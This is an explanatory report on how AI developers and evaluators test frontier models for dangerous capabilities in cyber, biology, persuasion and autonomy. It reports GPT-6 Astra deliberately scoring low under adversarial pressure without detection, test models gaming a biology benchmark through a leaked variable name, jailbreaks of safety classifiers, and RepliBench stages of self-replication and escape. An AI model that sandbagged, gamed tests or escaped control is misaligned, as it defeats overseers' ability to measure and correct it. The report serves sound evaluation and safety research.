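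That decision fits the threshold's purpose, which is to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems. It also means that the second test measures more than capability, because an unchanged model could take Anthropic over the threshold if the chip shortage ended. The first test partly fixes this, since it would catch a model able to replace the whole research staff regardless of the chip supply. A model that could do only most of their work might still meet neither test. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

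### From a test to a finding

Developers produce many versions of a model and cannot fully test each one, so they start with quick screening. When a Google model finishes a round of post-training (the training that follows the main text-prediction stage), staff check its origin, size and general benchmark scores for signs that it is materially stronger than the last version they fully assessed. They may also run light, automated versions of the dangerous capability tests. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model its framework covers.

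Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, not counting low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It repeats the assessment if a later version improves enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. The main tests are "early warning evaluations", which staff build from particular threat scenarios to find out how close the model is to a threshold.

Google compares evidence of a model's capabilities with an alert threshold, set below the Critical Capability Level so that staff are warned before a model reaches that level. In a hypothetical example, if a score of 80 marked the Critical Capability Level, models gained 5 points between assessments, and better elicitation could add another 5, the alert threshold would need to be 70 or lower. Google may also draw on expert assessments. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff and outside experts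 examine more closely how near it is to the Critical Capability Level and draw up a response.

Google can make the alert threshold stricter if progress is faster than expected. But if staff conclude that a model is still far from the real threshold, the response may include updating the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards. This is sensible when the old alert threshold was a bad guess, but a company could also keep updating it until there was no buffer left. Anthropic used to require a fixed sixfold buffer but dropped the requirement in October 2024, saying the science was not mature enough to specify precisely how large a buffer should be.

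OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test in advance. A model that crosses it may have reached the capability threshold, but the result does not prove that it has. OpenAI can then order a deep dive, such as a study in a working laboratory, an attempt by experts to draw out dangerous help, or an evaluation by an outside organisation.

After testing, OpenAI's staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. It considers all the evidence, so it may discount a high score from a test it considers flawed. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions.

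### What a score can establish

A low score rules out a capability only if a model that had the capability would have scored higher. Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and suppose a model without the skill always scores low. If their elicitation would bring out the skill 95% of the time, a low score reduces that chance to 0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8), or about 1%. If their elicitation would bring it out only half the time, a low score reduces the chance to about 11%.

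OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its strongest settings and with the best available tools. If it plans to publish the weights, it may also fine-tune the model as an attacker could. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because somebody may find a better way to draw out its abilities after release. Google notes that attackers may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous skill than its own testers do. It is less concerned about this for AI research, where it doesn't expect others to try much harder than it does.

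Refusals can hide a model's capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 60-question test of practical laboratory know-how with an indicative threshold of 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined to answer many questions fully. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Those percentages would be consistent with 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%.

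High scores can mislead as well. In another biology test, the model was given sets of five candidate proteins and had to pick those that would bind to a target, without being told how many were right. Some test versions of the model worked out the number from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test.

Even when a model takes no shortcuts, the test is only a proxy for the real task. On 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 31%, roughly the level of the best fifth of experts. Astra scored 55.78%. It is better than most experts at choosing the correct statements about a failed experiment, but a novice also needs manual skill and the right materials. The score is a good reason to suspect that the model could help a novice, but confirming this would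 take a study with real novices.

### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In an inability argument, the developer argues that the model could not cause a particular harm, even if someone wanted it to and there were no safeguards. The developer claims that causing the harm takes at least a certain level of capability, that the tests would have shown if the model had reached that level, and that they did not. The developer also claims that the model will not become much stronger before the next tests.

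Google's rule that a model below every capability level poses an acceptable risk is a version of this argument. The companies place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI's advisory group may simply conclude that a model lacks the capability if it stays under all the indicative thresholds. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its predefined tests with a requirement for "an affirmative case" that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold, so an unclear result counts against the model.

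The weakest step in an inability argument is the claim that the tests would have shown the capability. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. The test was adversarial, so it is not evidence that Astra held back on its own initiative, and OpenAI's other tests found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety restrictions. But inability arguments were attractive because nobody had to know what a model was inclined to do. If a model can fake a low score undetected, the argument works only with evidence that the model is not inclined to do so.

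Anthropic expects inability arguments to become less useful as models improve. It thinks a developer's case about the risk of sabotage by AI systems can be fairly simple at first and "rely heavily on capability limitations". Later, the case will probably also need monitoring, restrictions on what the systems can change, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive or sabotage.

### Claude Opus 4: a threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

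Anthropic first released a model under ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer argue that the model fell below its threshold for helping people with basic technical training get CBRN weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below this threshold to be released under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards, but it had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. Anthropic therefore decided to have stronger safeguards ready for its next frontier model, whether or not that model needed them.

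Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how one controlled trial tested that model, Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

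*Primers • Claude 4*, a set of technical notes on the models, reports a score of 25% for the control group and 63% for the Opus 4 group, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. The second score is 2.53 times the first, which is below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times for acceptable uplift. But if both scores were off by their full margins, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule the threshold out. For Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released at the same time, the ratio was 1.70.

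The other evidence was mixed. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from Opus 4 reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. But The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reports that Anthropic found both models still made mistakes serious enough to keep many would-be attackers from succeeding. Opus 4 also could not consistently carry out short computational biology tasks, even with specialised tools.

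On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them. It had ruled out the need for the stricter ASL-4, and it released Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 safeguards because the smaller model had not come close to the threshold. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that the company was not certain Opus 4 posed a severe bioweapon risk but had not been able to exclude it.

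Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how exactly Anthropic had reached this conclusion. The question is fair, since a two-day trial of written plans gives little evidence of whether anyone could carry them out in a laboratory. The evidence would have been weak proof that Opus 4 was dangerous, but Anthropic's rule did not require such proof. The company had to show that the model was safely below the threshold, and a trial with such wide margins of error could not show that.

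The safeguards were narrow. Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that they were meant to prevent extended help with a whole project, not to stop someone from looking up a single common fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin. The main concern was "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably get past the safeguards on question after question.

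Ordinary users could still use Opus 4 for almost everything else, though the classifiers would sometimes block a harmless question about biology. Organisations that passed Anthropic's checks could receive exemptions for legitimate research. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. One control limited how quickly data could leave the systems where the weights were kept, so that stealing such large files would take longer and be easier to detect.

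Anthropic said at the time that it might remove the safeguards if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The safeguards have since become standard practice. Anthropic promises in its current policy to maintain or improve them, and it released the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

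OpenAI was similarly unsure about Astra in August 2026 before it reached a definite finding. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been High in cyber. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the night before it had concluded it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training.

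On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later.

If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI halted only some of its work. It had already paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved. It then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls and held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra. On August 28 it restarted a large run after putting new safety requirements in place. Neither announcement said when OpenAI had specified the safeguards and controls that the framework requires, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether all development should have stopped for a time.

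Astra's scores were far above GPT-5.6 Sol's. The security company Irregular ran the last two tests in the table, and OpenAI ran the others.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Working out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploiting flaws in software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
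| FrontierCyber | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Completing long attack tasks at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI doubted this result because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI then built a new version of the test with 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

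The most important evidence came from laboratory attacks on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

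These results clearly satisfy "without human intervention", but they match the rest of the wording less closely. The threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's own experts described exploits in one browser and one operating system. In Irregular's tests, Astra also successfully attacked browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it did not breach any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Someone reading the threshold more strictly could have kept Astra at High.

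OpenAI's reading is still more reasonable. Its evaluations give a lower bound on the model's capability, and a model that breaks a current browser in under two days will probably break other things if more people spend longer trying. The vague wording also helped. If the threshold had required, say, ten fully hardened systems, OpenAI would have had to wait for ten successes before applying its strictest safeguards.

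The finding covered only cyber. Astra was below High in AI self-improvement. It solved 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research, some of which had taken experienced researchers days to fix, but that score was under the indicative threshold. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry. Three of four tests were over their indicative thresholds, but two of those three may have become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI said further laboratory studies with real participants might change its conclusion. Sixteen months after Opus 4, a leading company's biological finding was therefore still a precaution. OpenAI could settle its doubts about cyber within a month because an attack on a browser either works or fails, and testing it doesn't require recruiting novices.

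OpenAI made Astra available to most people on September 3, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. Wider access was to follow through Daybreak Blue, a programme for organisations and individuals who verify their identity and do defensive work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw is real) with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. In a separate test of requests outside the programme's scope, it fully completed only 3.5%, even with Daybreak Blue access.

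OpenAI also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered high-risk, and it monitored Astra's tool use for actions the model took without authorisation. OpenAI warned that this monitoring might pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cyber. In ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, a user might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the programming interface would stop. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some businesses and agencies from finding and fixing their own weaknesses.

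On September 22, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It treated both as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and gave them the safeguards it had designed for the GPT-5.6 models.

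## What is measured in cyber, biology, persuasion and autonomy

OpenAI could be more certain about Astra's hacking than about its help with biology, partly because testers measure the two in different units. Persuasion and autonomy each have their own units.

| Domain | What testers count | What they compare it with | The feared harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Tasks completed, and how long those tasks take a person | Security professionals | Break-ins to defended systems that people rely on |
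| Biology | Correct answers; novices who complete laboratory work | Scientists with PhDs; novices who have only the internet | Somebody making and releasing a pathogen |
| Persuasion | Movement in people's stated opinions | People in a control group | Swayed elections, fraud, the spread of extremism |
| Autonomy | How long a person needs for the tasks a model can complete; steps towards self-replication | Software and machine-learning professionals | AI systems that nobody can control |

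### Cyber: task success and task length

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, uses four levels, from a non-expert with some technical background to someone with at least ten years in the field. AISI usually gives a model ten attempts at each task and averages the results.

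In late 2023, models succeeded less than 9% of the time on apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with one to three years of professional experience. By 2025 the best models succeeded half the time, and AISI had tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. Scores also depend on how testers set up the model. When AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one leading model, its success rate on a set of development tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

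Success rates are awkward for tracking progress over several years because they depend on the mix of tasks and can barely rise once models solve nearly all of them. AISI therefore also tracks the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains the method. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then used each model's successes and failures to calculate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

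In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raised the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to almost six times. Two models AISI tested later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend.

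Part of the difficulty was that AISI had nearly run out of hard tasks. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same with five, and with the sixth after AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. That limit is deliberately low. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length for them. The published lengths are therefore useful for comparing models but understate what each one can do.

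Other evidence supports a doubling time of several months. When AISI left out any single model from before Mythos Preview, its estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. But the three groups used much the same method, so a flaw in measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human would affect all their estimates.

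AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to chain many steps together. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI got these Mythos Preview results from a later version of the model. The version it first tested had not completed both ranges, so a finding about a model can go out of date before the company releases a successor.

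These networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. The main gap between the test and the feared harm is that nobody is watching for an intruder. This also makes a result like 3 successes in 10 attempts hard to interpret. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7^10). But in a network with alert staff, they might lock the attacker out after the first failure. OpenAI's laboratory attacks with Astra narrowed the gap by using current products as targets, and AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

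The cyber series also gives some idea of how long a capability stays with the companies that developed it. AISI compared GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 was about as good as a closed model released four months earlier on individual tasks, and it matched one released seven months earlier on the ranges. Both gaps are short if safeguards are meant to give defenders time to prepare.

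### Biology: expert questions

AISI tests biological and chemical knowledge with two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on topics such as experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first overtook the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than they did, which implies a score of around 61%.

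In troubleshooting tests, the model has to work out what went wrong with an experiment, which is closer to the help a novice would need. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and the best models scored nearly 90% higher than the experts. Some of AISI's questions include photographs, since a beginner may not know how to describe what is in the dish. Models overtook the experts on these questions in mid-2025.

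AISI has also measured uplift in written work by asking people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). An odds ratio can look more dramatic than the underlying change in probability. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of 54%, which would still be a very large improvement.

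The largest direct trial did not find that beginners do much better in a laboratory with a model than without one, although the results above suggest they should.

### Biology: the laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Active Site, a research organisation, ran the trial in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, where they tried to learn five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or protocols.

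Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to have access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

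The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance alone could easily produce this difference. No individual task showed a statistically significant difference among all participants either.

The secondary results were more favourable to the models. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more people completed the step in the model group than in the internet group. Finally, they combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model, chosen after the trial, and estimated that having a language model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42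 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

This interval is consistent with no benefit, but also with a benefit large enough to worry about. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, but fewer did. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Even the 2.53-fold difference in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 would fit inside this interval, although that trial graded plans rather than finished experiments. Hong and colleagues' null result is good evidence against a huge effect in 2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one.

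The reasons the models did so well on questions but helped the novices so little are partly disputed. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. Another explanation is that novices don't know what to ask and can't recognise a bad answer. Benchmark questions written by experts remove both problems. During the trial, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

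A reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND points to a simpler cause: the models often gave wrong advice. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a further co-author went through the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. Before any bench work, participants had to make some choices that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the correct materials, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used them. The reanalysis found that only 29 had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

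This raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The higher figure is probably too optimistic for the whole group, because people who made the right choices on the computer may also have been better in the laboratory. But some of the failures did come from the models' mistakes, which can disappear as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial with current models might therefore find more uplift, though better advice alone doesn't prove that it would.

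The trial also casts some doubt on the idea that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, a SecureBio essay by Jia, Bostock, Mak and several colleagues, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If novices can learn those skills without a model, the barrier is weaker than many people assume and a model has less to add, so the risk can be high even when uplift is low.

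Evidence on whether heavier use helps is inconsistent too. In AISI's internal laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. People who are doing well might also keep asking questions because they have something to ask about, so a correlation in either direction would not show how much the model helped.

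This kind of trial differs greatly from a biological attack. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, all of which made the trial easier than an attack. But a determined group might have more than eight weeks, some relevant training and a better model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

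### Persuasion: changes in what people believe

Persuasion tests need human participants, because language models used as stand-ins are much easier to persuade. In AISI's experiments, people discussed political issues with different models, and AISI measured their attitudes before and after. The measure is the average change in attitude, in percentage points, compared with a control group, since some people would answer slightly differently the second time anyway.

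AISI found that larger models were more persuasive. To check that size was responsible, it gave a range of open-source models the same conversational training, so that they differed mainly in size. The larger ones were still more persuasive, and the same trend appeared among commercial models.

Training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger. AISI tried two methods, separately and together. One trained the model to imitate successful persuasive conversations. The other used a second model to choose, from several possible replies, the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With this kind of training, small open-source models could rival much larger and more expensive ones. Testing a model as released may therefore be a poor guide to how persuasive a political campaign could make it, and a compute threshold would be a particularly poor one.

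Greater persuasiveness also tended to come with lower accuracy. The most persuasive instruction AISI tried, which was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, also made more of the models' claims false. Someone who measures only the change in opinion would miss this, though most people would consider being persuaded by false claims much worse than by true ones.

The Shanghai laboratory's experiment with 8,913 people instead measured the share of conversations in which a person's rating moved at all in the intended direction. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model moves everybody by one point on a ten-point scale, and another moves only a quarter of people, but by six points. The first has a success rate of 100% and an average effect of 1 point, compared with 25% and 1.5 points for the second. The first model might be more useful to a campaign that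 needs many people to shift slightly, while someone recruiting for a violent group would probably prefer the second.

A change of opinion after a conversation does not show that a model could sway an election. Participants rate their opinions while the arguments are fresh, but to affect a vote, the change has to last until polling day and survive the other side's arguments. Researchers have to question the same people again weeks later to find out whether it lasts. A rating scale also measures only belief, but people have to act on their new opinions to affect a vote, which is why Google's threshold for harmful manipulation covers behaviour as well.

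The number of people a chatbot reaches matters at least as much as how far it shifts their views. If a conversation moved support for a candidate by 5 points among the people who had it, and 2% of voters had it, overall support would move by 0.1 points. If 13% had it, overall support would move by 0.65 points, enough to decide a close election. The 5 points and the 2% are hypothetical, but the 13% is AISI's estimate, from a survey of nearly 2,500 people, of the share of eligible UK voters who used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election.

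Those voters were mostly looking for information, and the chatbots were presumably not trying to win them over. AISI ran randomised trials comparing this kind of use with ordinary internet searches. Both increased people's belief in accurate information and reduced their belief in misinformation, and chatbots and searches had almost exactly the same effect. This is reassuring about the chatbots of that time, but it has little bearing on a model trained to persuade, and AISI notes that other studies of misinformation have found different results.

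Some influence works through emotional attachment rather than argument. In an AISI survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. AISI also studied an online forum for users of the companion service Character.AI. The forum normally had about 33 new posts an hour, but during one outage it had more than 30 times as many. Many posts during outages described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. A company whose outages cause these feelings might be able to exploit them deliberately. But forum posts come from the users who care most, and neither the posts nor the survey measures how easily a companion could change its users' beliefs or get them to do something harmful.

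### Autonomy: the time horizon

The most widely used measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Length means the time a human expert would take, as in AISI's cyber tests, which borrowed the method. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes at 50% reliability. The horizon of the leading models had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

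METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how an evaluation works. Staff first adjust the tools around the model on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all. Automated checks and human reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring instead of doing the work. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form, the probability of success at a task that takes a person time *t* is

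p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. This is the same curve as the one that relates a model's level to a task's difficulty, with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. As a rough check, going from 50 minutes to 27 hours in the 20 months between the two reports takes about five doublings, or one every four months. This need not match the reported rate exactly, because the 50-minute and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks.

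"50% at 27 hours" means that METR would expect the model to succeed about half the time on a task that takes a skilled professional 27 hours, or more than three working days. The task would have to be similar to METR's own, and the professional would have to be new to the project. The model might finish much sooner, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

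OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 27-hour figure likewise doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of completing each task of that length, or that it can do half of every 27-hour job.

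A 50% success rate is too low for many purposes, so METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. If k were 1, an invented value that keeps the arithmetic simple, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 6.75 hours, since 1 / (1 + 6.75/27) = 0.8. The right figure depends on the threat. An attacker who can easily try again may be content with 50%, while a model that would be caught after one mistake needs to be far more reliable.

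### How far to trust the horizon

The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. Long tasks are expensive to time because somebody has to pay experts to spend days on each one. When METR (2026) enlarged its earlier set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long ones. By May it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. The November tasks raised that limit, but at tenfold growth a year, a horizon of 27 hours would become 270 hours by late 2027. Timing one expert on a task that long would take almost seven working weeks.

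Errors in the human times affect the horizon much more than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in those times included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's experts were consistently faster or slower than typical ones by as much as individual experts differ. With an error of that size, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time would stay the same, because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same amount also multiplies every model's horizon by that amount. It would be wrong if METR had used stronger experts for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

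Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and appear as equal steps on METR's chart.

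Another objection is that real work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained, clearly specified and easy for a computer to grade. METR agrees, and has found that models do considerably worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check grades it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared a projected 80% horizon of 26.7 hours with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use inside the companies. The projection was 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times as long as Google's, which would put the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

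This comparison exaggerates the gap, though the gap is real. Naam's 26.7 hours is for 80% reliability and is projected from a separate capability index, not measured by METR, whereas METR's 27 hours is for 50% reliability. A measured 80% horizon would probably still be hours long, many times longer than 12 minutes. Staff may also give a model some tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses. For a dangerous capability evaluation, the important question is which kind of work a threat resembles. Breaking into a server resembles METR's tasks because it has a checkable answer, while running a criminal business or a research programme for months is much more like office work.

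METR's November tests included some work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

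For automated AI research, an evaluator can also look at the effect on a company's actual progress, as Anthropic's threshold requires. Newsroom America reports that a METR study of this kind from earlier in November suggested AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot easily check this figure. METR published the study with heavy redactions, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence.

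### Autonomy: self-replication

A long time horizon doesn't establish that a model could keep running outside its developer's control. AISI's RepliBench benchmark tests some of the skills this would require. Its tasks cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, copying the model onto new machines and keeping it running there. On a subset of 11 tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

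The models were best at the early stages, such as acquiring money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and keep the copies running. To escape, a model would have to complete the stages in sequence. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would get through all four only 13% of the time (0.6^4). That figure would be higher if the model could retry failed stages, and lower if it did worse at the later ones.

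AISI's tasks are also simplified versions of the real ones, and a model in the real world would have to avoid detection throughout. Even perfect scores would show only that a model could replicate itself if it tried. As of the 2025 trends report, AISI had no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate.

### Why the scores do not add up

Suppose a model completes 80% of a set of expert cyber tasks, raises novices' success in the laboratory from 5% to 8%, moves opinions by 8 percentage points and has a time horizon of 27 hours. A regulator with money for only one set of safeguards might want to know where the model is most dangerous, but these figures can't be compared directly. The first three are percentages of different things (attempts, people and an opinion scale), and the fourth is a length of time. Scoring 80% on the cyber tasks and moving opinions by 8 points doesn't make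 the model ten times as good at hacking as at persuasion.

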